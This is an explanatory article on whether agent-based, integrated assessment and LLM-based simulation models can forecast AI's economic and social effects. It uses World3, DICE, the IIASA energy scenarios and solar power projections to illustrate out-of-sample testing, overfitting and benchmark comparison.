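# Can large simulation models of the economy and society forecast AI's impacts?

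## Kinds of simulation model and how their forecasts are tested

Large simulation models of the economy and society are computer programs that represent people, firms, markets or whole countries with rules and equations, and calculate how they change from one month, quarter or year to the next. Central banks use them when they set interest rates, and governments use them to compare climate policies. Researchers now also use them to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, jobs, wages and social behaviour, from a few years to several decades ahead.

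Some of these quantities are harder to forecast than others. Growth is a single total that statistical offices publish every quarter. Employment and wages are harder because they depend on which tasks AI takes over, whether the people who did them can move to other work, and whether lower prices bring in new customers. Social behaviour, such as how people vote, whom they trust and how they spend an evening, often has no official statistics, so even a definite forecast of it can be impossible to check. A model could forecast next year's output accurately and still be useless for forecasting wages in 2040.

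### Agents, coupled systems and language models

In an agent-based model (ABM), many households, firms or other actors follow rules and interact, and the program adds up totals such as gross domestic product (GDP) from what they do. In the technical definition given by Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, each agent has fixed attributes, such as a firm's industry, and variables that change, such as its cash. The program draws the variables' next values from a probability distribution determined by their past values and by some parameters that hold for the whole system. It never solves for the prices at which supply equals demand. This is the main difference from the standard central-bank model, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which households and firms plan ahead and markets clear subject to frictions.

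An agent-based model small enough to run by hand has three agents: a designer, a café owner and a plumber. The plumber buys designs, the designer eats at the café, and the café owner hires the plumber. Each follows one rule: spend four fifths of last period's income plus 20 from savings. While each earns 100, each spends 80 plus 20, so incomes stay the same. Then the plumber starts sending half of the design money to a foreign AI service.

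| Income | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Café owner | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Plumber | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 250 | 210 |

In period 1 only the designer loses income, because the designer's spending is still based on the old income of 100. In period 2 the designer spends 0.8 × 50 + 20 = 60 at the café, so the café owner, whose work AI has not changed, earns 40 less. The plumber loses income in period 3.

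If the AI service is free instead, and the plumber spends the spare 50 at the café, the designer's income still drops to 50, but total income stays at 300 in both periods. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but they make different assumptions about where the saved money goes. Running the program more often can't show which assumption is right.

Full-size models work the same way with far more detail. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes software for national ABMs that builds on an earlier model of Austria. The software takes in national accounts, business statistics and tables of what each industry buys from the others, so that the simulated economy starts with the GDP and industry sizes of a real quarter. In each simulated quarter, households and firms form expectations by extending recent trends, firms hire, buyers search for sellers, banks lend within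 limits on their capital, and the central bank sets its interest rate. The program then reports GDP, inflation, employment and figures for separate industries. Many of these actions involve chance, so researchers run the program many times and average the results. It can simulate Austria with about 8 million agents, one for each real actor, or with a sample of 8,000.

An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins a model of a technical or natural system to a model of the economy, with feedback between them. The IAMC's *Integrated assessment models*, a guide from a consortium of such modellers, describes the usual case, in which energy, land use and the economy interact with the climate up to the end of the century. The modeller enters population trends, technology costs and policy assumptions. For each period, the model calculates output, energy use and emissions, and in many versions the resulting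 warming and the harm it does to output. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, replaces the climate with AI development. An IAM produces a set of paths over time, for example of growth and investment. Many IAMs have one representative household, whereas an ABM has thousands or millions of different ones. Some IAMs also solve for the whole path of investment at once, instead of working forward without foresight, to make consumption over the entire period as valuable as possible.

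In an LLM social simulation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, produces the answers or actions of the simulated people. The researcher gives the LLM a description of each person, such as an age and a job or a long interview, and then a question or a situation. The LLM writes the person's response, and in more elaborate versions this text becomes part of other simulated people's situations at the next step. The researcher then counts the survey answers or logged actions. The modeller does not have to specify how a café owner reacts to a bad month, because the LLM generates a reaction from patterns in its training text. This spares the modeller many arbitrary choices, but the rule behind the reaction is hard to inspect. LLM simulations can overlap with ABMs, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona list LLMs among the possible sources of behavioural rules for economic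 ABMs.

### Forecasts, scenarios, exposure and mechanisms

People use "prediction" for at least four different outputs of these models, and different evidence counts against each. An example using customer-service work and the number 20 percent can show the differences.

An unconditional forecast states what will happen, for example, that customer-service employment will be 20 percent lower in 2030 than today. Comparing it with the actual 2030 figure tests it directly. If the forecaster gives a range, such as a 90 percent chance of a fall between 10 and 30 percent, one miss is only weak evidence that the stated probability was wrong. If many such ranges miss much more than one time in ten, that is strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are unreliable.

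A scenario, or conditional projection, states what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example that employment in 2030 will be 20 percent lower if firms adopt AI at a given speed. *Projection*, a glossary entry from Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services, repeats the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, by which projections depend on developments that "may or may not be realized". A projection therefore counts against the model only if its assumptions held and the projected result did not follow. If firms adopt AI more slowly than assumed, higher employment in 2030 does not show that the model was wrong. Researchers can still test the model afterwards by running it again with the actual speed of adoption.

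The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says that a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely". By this definition, anyone who presents one AI scenario as the central case has made a forecast, even if they label it a projection.

An exposure measure estimates the share of work that AI could technically do, for example 20 percent of customer-service tasks. The measure is wrong if AI systems fail at those tasks when tested, or if the list of tasks misdescribes the job. It doesn't predict when AI will be used or what will happen to jobs, so neither steady employment nor layoffs can show whether it is right. Forecasting unemployment from exposure also requires a model of how employers and workers will respond, and including their responses can reverse the ranking of which occupations are most at risk. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a 2021 agent-based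 model of the labour market in which occupations with less automation risk could still see more unemployment, because their workers had fewer other occupations to move into.

An exploration of mechanisms shows that certain rules are enough to produce a certain pattern. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling*, it shows that a slight preference for similar neighbours can produce racially segregated neighbourhoods, even without policies that require segregation. The model does not establish what segregated any real city. Similarly, the café economy above shows that a loss of design work can affect a café, but not how often this happens. It would count against such a result if the code contained an error or if a small change in the rules made the pattern disappear. If a researcher uses the mechanism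 to explain a real event, evidence about how people behave also matters.

Modellers disagree about whether a model of this last type needs to make predictions. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including finding plausible bounds on outcomes and showing which uncertainties matter most. He pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, though nobody can predict when and where the next one will happen. In *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), Thompson and Derr replied that separating explanation from prediction goes against centuries of scientific practice. They attributed Epstein's view to a mistaken fear that ABMs need defending against the criticism that they do not forecast.

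Epstein is right that a model can be useful without forecasting. But his example of plate tectonics is weaker than it looks, because the theory does predict where earthquakes will cluster, and geologists can check that. His defence also doesn't help a finance ministry that needs a forecast of how many jobs will be lost by 2035, because a plausible mechanism is not by itself a reason to trust a model's forecast.

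### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Every model here has parameters, such as the four fifths in the café economy. Calibration means setting them so that the model matches known data. Some values come straight from statistics. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe how to search for the others. The modeller runs the model with many combinations of parameters and reduces each simulated history, and the real one, to a few summary statistics, such as average unemployment or the number of bankruptcies. The modeller then adds up the differences between the simulated and real statistics for each combination and keeps the combinations with the smallest totals. An ABM also needs initialisation, which means setting the starting state of every agent. This can take more code than the model itself.

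A model's forecasts can depend on which summary statistics it is fitted to. A modeller who matches only the unemployment rate and the spread of wages, they warn, may fail to determine how hard people search for work. Two versions of the model could then fit the past equally well but give different forecasts once AI pushes many people into searching at once.

With enough parameters, a model can match almost any short history, including the parts due to chance. This is called overfitting, and a small example shows how it harms forecasts. Suppose unemployment was 5.0, 5.2 and 5.6 percent in three successive years. The curve 5.0 − 0.1*t* + 0.1*t*², where *t* is the number of the year, has three adjustable numbers and passes exactly through all three points. A naive rule with no adjustable numbers predicts that the rate will stay at its last value. At the end of year 3, both forecast the rate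 for years 4 and 5.

| Year | Actual rate | Curve | Naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 (forecast) | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 (forecast) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |

The usual measure of forecast error is the root mean squared error (RMSE). With *F* for a forecast, *A* for the actual value and *N* for the number of forecasts,

RMSE = √[ Σ(*F* − *A*)² / *N* ].

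Squaring the errors keeps those in opposite directions from cancelling, and it gives one large error more weight than several small ones. Over years 2 and 3, the curve's RMSE is zero and the naive rule's is √[(0.04 + 0.16)/2], or 0.32 percentage points. But over years 4 and 5, the curve's RMSE is √[(0.49 + 1.69)/2], or 1.04 percentage points, about ten times the naive rule's 0.10.

Years 4 and 5 provide an out-of-sample test because the modeller did not use their data to build or calibrate the model. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, warn that the errors left over after fitting do not reliably indicate how large the errors of real forecasts will be. The naive rule is the benchmark model, a simple method that a complex model must beat to show that its complexity helps. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, listed as basic requirements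 comparing a method with reasonable alternatives, fixing the criteria in advance and using a large sample of forecast errors. Besides "no change", common benchmarks in economics are the autoregression (AR), which forecasts a series from its own recent values, and the vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series together from the recent values of all of them.

Real models fail this test too. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three leading models that explained the value of the dollar using money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one model, trade balances. Models of this kind fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated them every month with the latest data and forecast the dollar one to twelve months ahead, from November 1976 to June 1981. Their benchmark was a random walk, which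 uses today's exchange rate as the forecast. They also gave the models a large advantage by supplying the true future values of money supplies, interest rates and the other inputs.

Apart from small gains in a few variants, the models still did not beat the benchmark. In runs that used price levels in place of money supplies, the benchmark's RMSE for the dollar against the German mark twelve months ahead was about 13 percent, and the three models' errors were between 15 and 18 percent. The models had the true inputs, so wrong assumptions about those inputs cannot explain their errors, and they failed as conditional projections as well as forecasts. The benchmark itself was poor, with an error of about 18 percent for the yen over a year, so a model could beat it and still be inaccurate.

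Present-day ABMs have a mixed forecasting record. Meligrana and colleagues started one variant of their model from each quarter between 2010 and 2019 for many EU countries and compared its errors over a four-quarter horizon with those of an AR benchmark. The ABM forecast investment notably better in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria. The AR benchmark, which contains no firms or households, tended to be more accurate in many countries on inflation and on GDP, which is probably the number most users want from such a model.

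Even a good score in a test like this deserves some suspicion, because researchers who test a model on the 2010s already know what happened then. They can adjust the model until it passes, or publish only the version that passed, without intending to deceive. Forecasts published before the data exist avoid this problem, but they are much rarer.

### Why AI is a hard target

Meligrana and colleagues had 40 starting points per country for a one-year forecast, one for each quarter over ten years. There is far less data for testing a ten-year forecast of AI's effects. Only seven complete, non-overlapping decades have passed since 1950, and none of them had AI systems like today's. The comparable events are steam power, electricity and computers, each of which spread over decades through a different economy. A modeller who calibrates on these has only a few observations and must still assume that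 AI resembles them.

The relationships between economic quantities may also change. For example, economists' estimates of how readily firms replace workers with machines come from older machines. Meese and Rogoff suspected that oil shocks, new trade patterns and policy changes had shifted their models' parameters during the 1970s, though they noted that this alone need not explain why a random walk did better. In the European test, Meligrana and colleagues attribute outliers such as Estonian consumption to large structural change, which is hard to capture with a fixed specification.

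One argument for DSGE models is that their households and firms work out the best response to whatever situation they face, including a new one, while an ABM with rules taken from past data may keep following those rules after conditions change. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona grant the equilibrium approach this advantage, but reply that its simplifications, such as perfect rationality and a single representative household, can miss crises and inequality. It is hard to say which weakness is worse for forecasting AI's effects. Neither approach solves the problem that people may change what they study or invest in because of such a forecast.

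Measurements of what AI can do also go out of date quickly, because they cover only the systems researchers tested and companies release new ones several times a year. If the share of tasks AI can do were doubling every year, an 18-month-old measurement would be too low by a factor of 2.8 when the simulation started. Modellers can use newer data, but that produces a new forecast, and they must wait again to see whether it is accurate.

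## World3 and the climate-economy models

World3 is the best known of the few whole-world simulations old enough to compare with several decades of later events. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it around 1970 for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to the public and sold millions of copies. It concluded that population and industry would probably outgrow what the planet can support and then collapse before 2100. The climate-economy models that came later are integrated assessment models, the form that GATE borrows.

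### Stocks, flows and delays

World3 uses system dynamics, a method that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester first developed to study companies. A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up over time, and flows, which fill or drain them. The equation for a stock is simple bookkeeping:

stock now = stock before + time step × (inflow − outflow).

For population, the inflow is births and the outflow is deaths. For industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, the inflow is investment and the outflow is wear. World3 has one world population, one combined nonrenewable resource and one class of long-lived pollution. Unlike an agent-based model, it doesn't represent individual people or firms.

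The flows depend on the stocks, and this creates feedback loops. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for further factories, so both stocks grow exponentially unless other loops restrain them. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate. Industry uses up resources and emits pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. Many of these effects arrive years late, so population and industry can pass a sustainable level before the restraining loops slow them down, which the modellers call overshoot.

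Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, translated the entire program into another programming language to find out how it worked. Of its roughly 150 equations, only 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. The rest link parts of the model and contain most of its more than 400 constants. Modellers can write these linking equations almost any way they like, whereas stock equations must follow bookkeeping rules. For example, the MIT team calculated life expectancy by multiplying together the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding. Adding the effects would have been just as natural, and losing all health services would then have reduced life expectancy far less.

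### The standard run

The team's main scenario, the standard run, assumes no great change in people's values or in how the world economy had worked since 1900. In 1970 about 95 percent of the nonrenewable resource is still in the ground, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use keeps growing. If it grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts

ln(1 + 0.04 × 250) / 0.04 ≈ 60 years.

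Doubling the supply extends this only to 76 years, which is why finding more resources helps so little in World3.

The collapse begins before the resource runs out, because extraction gets harder. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) gives the figures from the team's technical report. Extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the resource is gone, but 60 percent once only a quarter is left. With less capital left for other work, investment no longer replaces what wears out, so industry shrinks and farming loses the fertiliser and fuel it depends on. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and health services fail. All this happens around the middle of the twenty-first century.

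When the team doubled the model's resource supply, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. A scenario with practically unlimited resources, 75 percent recycling, doubled crop yields and 75 percent less pollution per unit of output delayed the collapse until late in the century. The model avoided collapse only when the team added deliberate limits on family size and industrial growth.

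### What the critics changed

Most economists thought the model left out technical progress, the main reason living standards had risen for two centuries. William Nordhaus of Yale attacked Forrester's earlier version in 1973 as "measurement without data". When the MIT team published a sequel in 1992, Nordhaus argued in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) that little had changed. He objected that the modellers had made up their equations instead of estimating them from data, and that the model did not allow industry to replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones or include continuing technical progress.

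He then built a much smaller model to show how much the last omission mattered. In it, the growth of output per person is

*g* = −[1 − *a*/(1 − *k*)]*n* − *br*/(1 − *k*) + *h*/(1 − *k*).

Here *n* is population growth, *r* is the fraction of the remaining resources used each year, and *h* is the rate of technical progress. The weights of labour, resources and capital in production are *a*, *b* and *k*, which Nordhaus set at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. He set *n* at 1 percent and *r* at 0.5 percent. With these values, crowding on fixed land lowers growth by 0.25 percentage points a year, resource depletion lowers it by 0.06 points, and the rest of the growth rate depends on *h*.

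| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person | Output per person after 100 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31% | 73 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | +0.94% | 254 |

Nordhaus put actual progress in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent a year, several times what is needed to avoid decline.

Nordhaus's formula also makes an optimistic assumption, that labour and capital can always substitute for a dwindling resource. He acknowledged this and listed conditions that would make decline unavoidable even with perfectly working markets, such as an essential resource with no substitute. He concluded that only evidence about substitution and progress could settle the dispute. This conclusion is more useful than either side's simulations because it identifies what researchers would have to measure.

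The most detailed early critique came from Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt (1973) at the University of Sussex. Their book was published in Britain as *Thinking about the Future* and elsewhere as *Models of Doom*, according to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025). The Sussex group questioned the data and argued that the MIT team underrated people's ability to solve environmental problems with technology. When they made technology improve a little every year instead of in a few one-off jumps, the collapse receded. The MIT team answered that some of its later scenarios assumed faster technological progress than history shows and still ended in decline. The rising cost of the technology caused the decline in those scenarios, so the dispute shifted to that cost, another quantity that nobody had measured.

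Researchers have also long disputed how fragile the results are. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) repeats the criticism that World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting conditions, and casts doubt on projections over such long periods. When Turner repeated some of the critics' runs, the paths changed a lot, but overshoot and collapse remained. These findings can both be true because changing the constants mostly moves the date and height of the peak, while adding steady technical progress, as Nordhaus did, can remove it.

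### Comparisons with fifty years of data

Turner compared the standard run and two other scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. For each variable, he calculated the root mean squared error and divided it by the average of the data. The standard run fit the data best, with errors below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. In 2000, its food per person differed from the actual figure by about 5 percent, and its industrial output per person was within 15 percent. He measured pollution by the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900, and the difference was about 15 percent.

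These are respectable numbers for a model from 1972, but they provide little evidence about a collapse. Every scenario in the book still has a growing economy in 2000. Pollution at that year's level shortens lives in World3 by only about 0.2 percent, and extraction has not yet become expensive. The mechanisms that later cause the collapse had hardly started to operate, so the data could test only the part of the model that produces growth. Turner also didn't compare World3 with a benchmark model. Extending the trends of the 1960s would also have given rising population, food and output, and might have scored just as well.

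Turner argued that a good match gives some support to the whole of such a connected model, because a serious flaw in one part would distort the other results. His own population figures are a counterexample. Actual birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run, but the two errors cancelled out, so the model's total population was almost right.

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington repeated the exercise with a 2004 revision of the model, ten variables and data up to about 2019. A scenario counted as a "closest fit" for a variable if it matched the data better than the others and stayed within set error limits, and tied scenarios all counted. The high-technology scenario was a closest fit for seven variables, the one with doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. Widely shared news that a business consultant had confirmed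 the collapse projected in 1972 overstated this result, because the standard run was no longer among the two best fits and one of those two ends in a moderate decline. The four scenarios barely diverge before 2020, and Herrington warned that a single new data point could change a count.

In the same study, however, the model's food per person moved in the opposite direction to the data in all four scenarios over the last five years compared. The movements were small, which exaggerates the percentage errors, but this is one of the few places where the model's output was already turning down and could be checked against data.

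An earlier version offers a sharper test. According to Nordhaus, the main scenario of the 1992 sequel had food per person peaking in 1994 and falling 40 percent over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaking around 2010 and then shrinking by about 4 percent a year. Instead, food supply per person kept rising, and industrial output kept growing after 2010, though more slowly. The modellers had estimated the scenario's stock of resources themselves, and in 1972 they had called that estimate optimistic. This weakens the defence that the stock was too small and so the scenario's conditions did not hold.

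Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted World3 to about 50 years of data. Their algorithm varied 35 parameters, one at a time and over many rounds. The total error fell by 18 percent, though the fit for food and human welfare got worse. The model still projected a collapse, now between 2024 and 2030. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 102 percent, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116. The algorithm also produced different sets of parameters from different starting values.

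All of these results come from calibrating the model, with no out-of-sample test. Nebel and colleagues consider the model's relationships valid only while the curves rise, because a collapsing society would reorganise itself. This caution is sensible, but it removes most of the reason to trust the model's projection of collapse. However, their projected dates are close enough to check soon.

### The defence that it was never a forecast

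Meadows and colleagues wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that their graphs were not exact predictions. They compared the exercise to describing the path of a thrown ball. Anyone can say that it will rise and then fall without knowing how high it will go. This is a fair answer to critics who claim that the book predicted collapse by 2000. Turner found that claim in textbooks, newspapers and a United Nations report, but no scenario in the book supports it.

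Calling the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) an illustration rather than a forecast is a poor answer to its other critics. The book calls a sudden decline the "most probable result" of continuing growth, and says that growth "will certainly stop within the next century" without major change. This wording makes it a forecast by the IPCC's definition. Comparing the world economy to a ball that must come down is also a forecast, and critics disputed whether the comparison was sound. According to the book's page, its message still holds today, which suggests that it was meant as more than an illustration.

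The modellers also wanted governments to act on the results. Hayes notes that Forrester advised a congressional committee in the 1970s to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Such advice is only good if the projection behind it is roughly right. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique from the research organisation RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was.

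The 1972 book forecast the shape of the curve, not its exact dates, on the condition that nothing major changed. Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, writes that its doom "did not play out". That is true of the dated peaks in the 1992 version, but it is too early to say so of the original, which allowed growth until about 2070. The main problem is that such a loose condition makes the forecast very hard to refute. If growth continues, a defender can always point to some major change, such as cheap solar power, lower birth rates or even the effect of the book's own warning. The forecast's survival for fifty years is therefore weak evidence for it.

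### DICE, from output to optimal policy

Nordhaus later built DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), the best-known integrated assessment model of the climate, for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. DICE represents the world as one economy with one representative household. Unlike World3, it includes a procedure for choosing the best policy. The 2016 version repeats the following calculation for every five-year period.

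1. **Output.** Gross output is *Y* = *A K*^0.3 *L*^0.7, where *K* is capital, *L* is population and *A* is the level of technology. Both *A* and *L* follow paths that the modeller enters.
2. **Emissions.** Industry emits *E* = *σ*(1 − *μ*)*Y*. The carbon intensity *σ* falls over time, and *μ* is the share of emissions that policy removes.
3. **Temperature.** Carbon builds up in the air and passes slowly into the oceans. The extra carbon in the air traps heat, and each doubling eventually warms the planet by about 3°C.
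4. **Damages.** Warming of *T* degrees above the pre-industrial level destroys a fraction *D* = 0.00236*T*² of output.
5. **Costs of cutting emissions.** These rise with *μ* to the power 2.6, so the last tonnes cost much more than the first.
6. **Optimal policy.** What remains of output goes to consumption or investment. A solver searches for the paths of *μ* and investment that make the household's consumption over several centuries as valuable as possible, counting later consumption for less.

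The model's policy recommendation is the carbon price that produces the chosen emissions cuts. In the 2016 version, the world warms by about 3.5°C by 2100 on the "optimal" path, far above the 2°C limit that governments had just agreed on in Paris.

This advice depends heavily on the damage function in step 4, as a one-period example with made-up costs shows. Suppose that the world warms by 4°C without policy and by 1.5°C if it eliminates all emissions, and that warming falls in proportion to the share of emissions cut. Eliminating all emissions costs 5 percent of output, and cutting a smaller share costs 5 percent times that share raised to the power 2.6. The table shows the results in percent of output, with Nordhaus's damage function and with damages three times as high.

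| Emissions removed | Warming | Cost of cuts | Damage | Total loss | Tripled damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0°C | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Half | 2.75°C | 0.8 | 1.8 | **2.6** | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Three quarters | 2.1°C | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | **5.6** |
| All | 1.5°C | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |

With the original damage function, removing half of emissions is the best of the four options and removing all of them is the worst. When damages are tripled and the physics and technology stay the same, removing three quarters is best, and removing all emissions is much better than doing nothing.

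*Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets* (Hänsel et al., 2020) showed a similar change in DICE itself. It used a damage estimate of nearly 7 percent of output at 3°C, about three times the original, updated the carbon cycle, and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with a panel of experts' views on discounting. For about three quarters of those views, the optimal path kept warming within the 2°C Paris target, while the original optimum was well above it. Because several changes contributed to this result, it does not isolate the effect of the damage function.

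At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $20 today, compared with about $226 at 1.5 percent. Temperature records can't settle which rate to use, because the choice is partly an ethical judgment about how much people now should care about people later.

### Pindyck's charge

In the 2013 article *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that climate-economy models reveal very little and are close to useless for policy analysis. He said that their discount rates were arbitrary but had huge effects, and that their damage functions had no basis in theory or data. He also thought that the models missed the most important reason for climate policy, the possibility of a catastrophe, and that their precise outputs gave a false impression of knowledge.

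The damage function supports his claim at high temperatures. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed another function in which damages are close to those of DICE at 2°C but reach half of all output at 6°C.

| Warming | DICE, 2016 version | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

No modern economy has experienced a world even 3°C warmer, so economists cannot use data to choose between the functions in the two columns where they differ most. The choice matters fairly little for the most likely amounts of warming. But if there is, say, a 5 percent chance of 6°C of warming, the expected loss from that chance alone is 0.4 percent of output with one function and 2.5 percent with the other.

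The modellers had several replies. Nordhaus pointed out that his damage function summarised a survey of published estimates, and that he had added a quarter for harms they omitted. This answers the complaint that he had no data, but not the complaint about extreme warming, because the surveyed studies hardly covered it. John Weyant, who has long organised comparisons of these models, answered in 2017 that they are mainly useful for comparing policies and finding out which assumptions matter. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued the same year that a government needs some explicit method if it must put a price on carbon damage for its regulations, and that better research is the way to improve weak damage functions.

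Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance and size of a catastrophe. That would avoid false precision, but an expert's answer also comes from a model, which nobody else can inspect. Forrester made the same argument for computer models in 1971. Recht, who recounts it, warns that adjusting a simulation's parameters makes people trust it more, whether or not it is accurate. On balance, Pindyck's criticism holds against quoting a single optimal temperature or carbon price from such a model, but it is much weaker against using the model to show how the answer changes with the damage function, as he did to make his own point.

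### When the output restates the input

A dispute from the 1980s shows how a large model can hide its assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had spent seven years studying the world's energy supply to 2030. Its scenarios gave a large role to nuclear power, including fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Bill Keepin, who worked at the institute, examined the computer files, and he and Brian Wynne reported the result in *Technical Analysis of IIASA Energy Scenarios*, published in Nature in 1984. The projected energy supplies were nearly the same as the numbers the analysts had entered, and small changes in assumed costs could produce a very different mix of energy sources. They concluded that the projections looked rigorous but rested on informal guesswork.

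The reason is the method, linear programming, which finds the cheapest way to meet demand within fixed limits. Suppose the world needs 100 units of energy, nuclear power costs 49 a unit and coal costs 50, and the analyst limits each to 80 units. The cheapest plan is 80 units of nuclear and 20 of coal. The 80 is the limit the analyst entered, though it looks like a finding. If nuclear power costs 51 instead, the cheapest plan becomes 20 units of nuclear and 80 of coal. That 4 percent change in cost is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about costs fifty years ahead.

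Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied that scenarios are not predictions, and that the team had used the models to check whether its judgements were consistent with one another. This is a legitimate use, but a consistency check cannot justify the choice of breeder reactors if that choice was one of the judgements fed into the models. Keepin's test was to change the inputs slightly and see whether the output did more than repeat them. It works on any model and needs no future data.

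### The solar record

The clearest forecasting failure among these models was about solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that in 2016, fourteen years early. By the end of 2024 it had more than 1,800 gigawatts, over seven times what the IEA had projected for 2030.

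Cost projections show the same error. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 integrated assessment model projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Fall in cost per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
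| Actual | 15% | 80% |

The usual defence, that these were scenarios and not forecasts, partly excuses the IEA's 2009 figure, which assumed that governments would adopt no new policies when in fact they adopted many. It does little to excuse the 2,905 cost projections, which came from scenarios with many different policy assumptions. None of them came close to what happened, so the fault lies in something the scenarios share.

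Creutzig and colleagues (2017), in *The Underestimated Potential of Solar Energy to Mitigate Climate Change*, give three reasons why models underestimated solar power. Manufacturers' costs fell faster with experience than the modellers had assumed. Many models left out the subsidies and guaranteed prices that created a market in countries such as Germany long before solar power could compete unaided. The modellers were also too optimistic about rivals such as nuclear power and carbon capture, so their models projected more of those and less solar. Way and colleagues add that many models set a minimum cost for solar power, and that actual costs fell below some of these minimums.

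Errors of this kind reinforce each other. As a rough rule, the cost of solar panels has fallen by a fifth or slightly more with each doubling of total capacity. Growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts is 3.4 doublings, which would cut the cost by 53 percent, while growth to 1,865 gigawatts is 6.3 doublings, which would cut it by 76 percent. A modeller who expects little solar power therefore also expects it to stay expensive, and the high cost then seems to justify the low forecast. World3 and DICE contain many feedback loops, but the energy models made this one too weak or cut it off by setting a minimum cost.

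A simple method would have done better. Way and colleagues extended the past relationship between experience and cost, with error ranges based on how well the same rule had worked for some fifty other technologies. Their method doesn't model households, power grids or optimal policy. A large energy model has to beat it to be useful for forecasting a technology whose cost has fallen steadily for decades, and over 2010 to 2020 the large models were far less accurate. The rule can't foresee when a technology will stop improving, and it can't forecast one that has no history yet.

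### What modellers have changed

Some researchers in the World3 tradition have built more detailed models. Nebel and colleagues describe Earth4All, published in 2022 for the book's fiftieth anniversary, which divides the world into regions and tracks inequality and social tension. In its pessimistic scenario, wellbeing declines slowly and there is no sudden collapse. Other researchers have built simpler models. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* starts from the two predator-prey equations, which can produce overshoot with four constants. Having fewer constants leaves less room for overfitting, but a model this small can't predict when events will happen either.

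Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published a new version of DICE in 2024. They raised estimated damages at 3°C from 2.1 to 3.1 percent of output and revised the treatment of the carbon cycle, risk and discounting. The optimal warming in 2100 fell below 3°C. Both the direction and the size of the change support the critics. The optimum fell by more than half a degree in eight years, mostly because the modellers had changed their minds about inputs.

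The most active research now tries to replace assumed damage functions with estimates from economic and weather records, but it hasn't yet produced stable numbers. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025) observed in *Reconsidering the Macroeconomic Damages of Severe Warming* that earlier estimates used only each country's own weather, although trade spreads the effects of bad weather between countries. Including global temperature raised the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from about 11 percent of output to about 40 percent. It also lowered the optimal warming from 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

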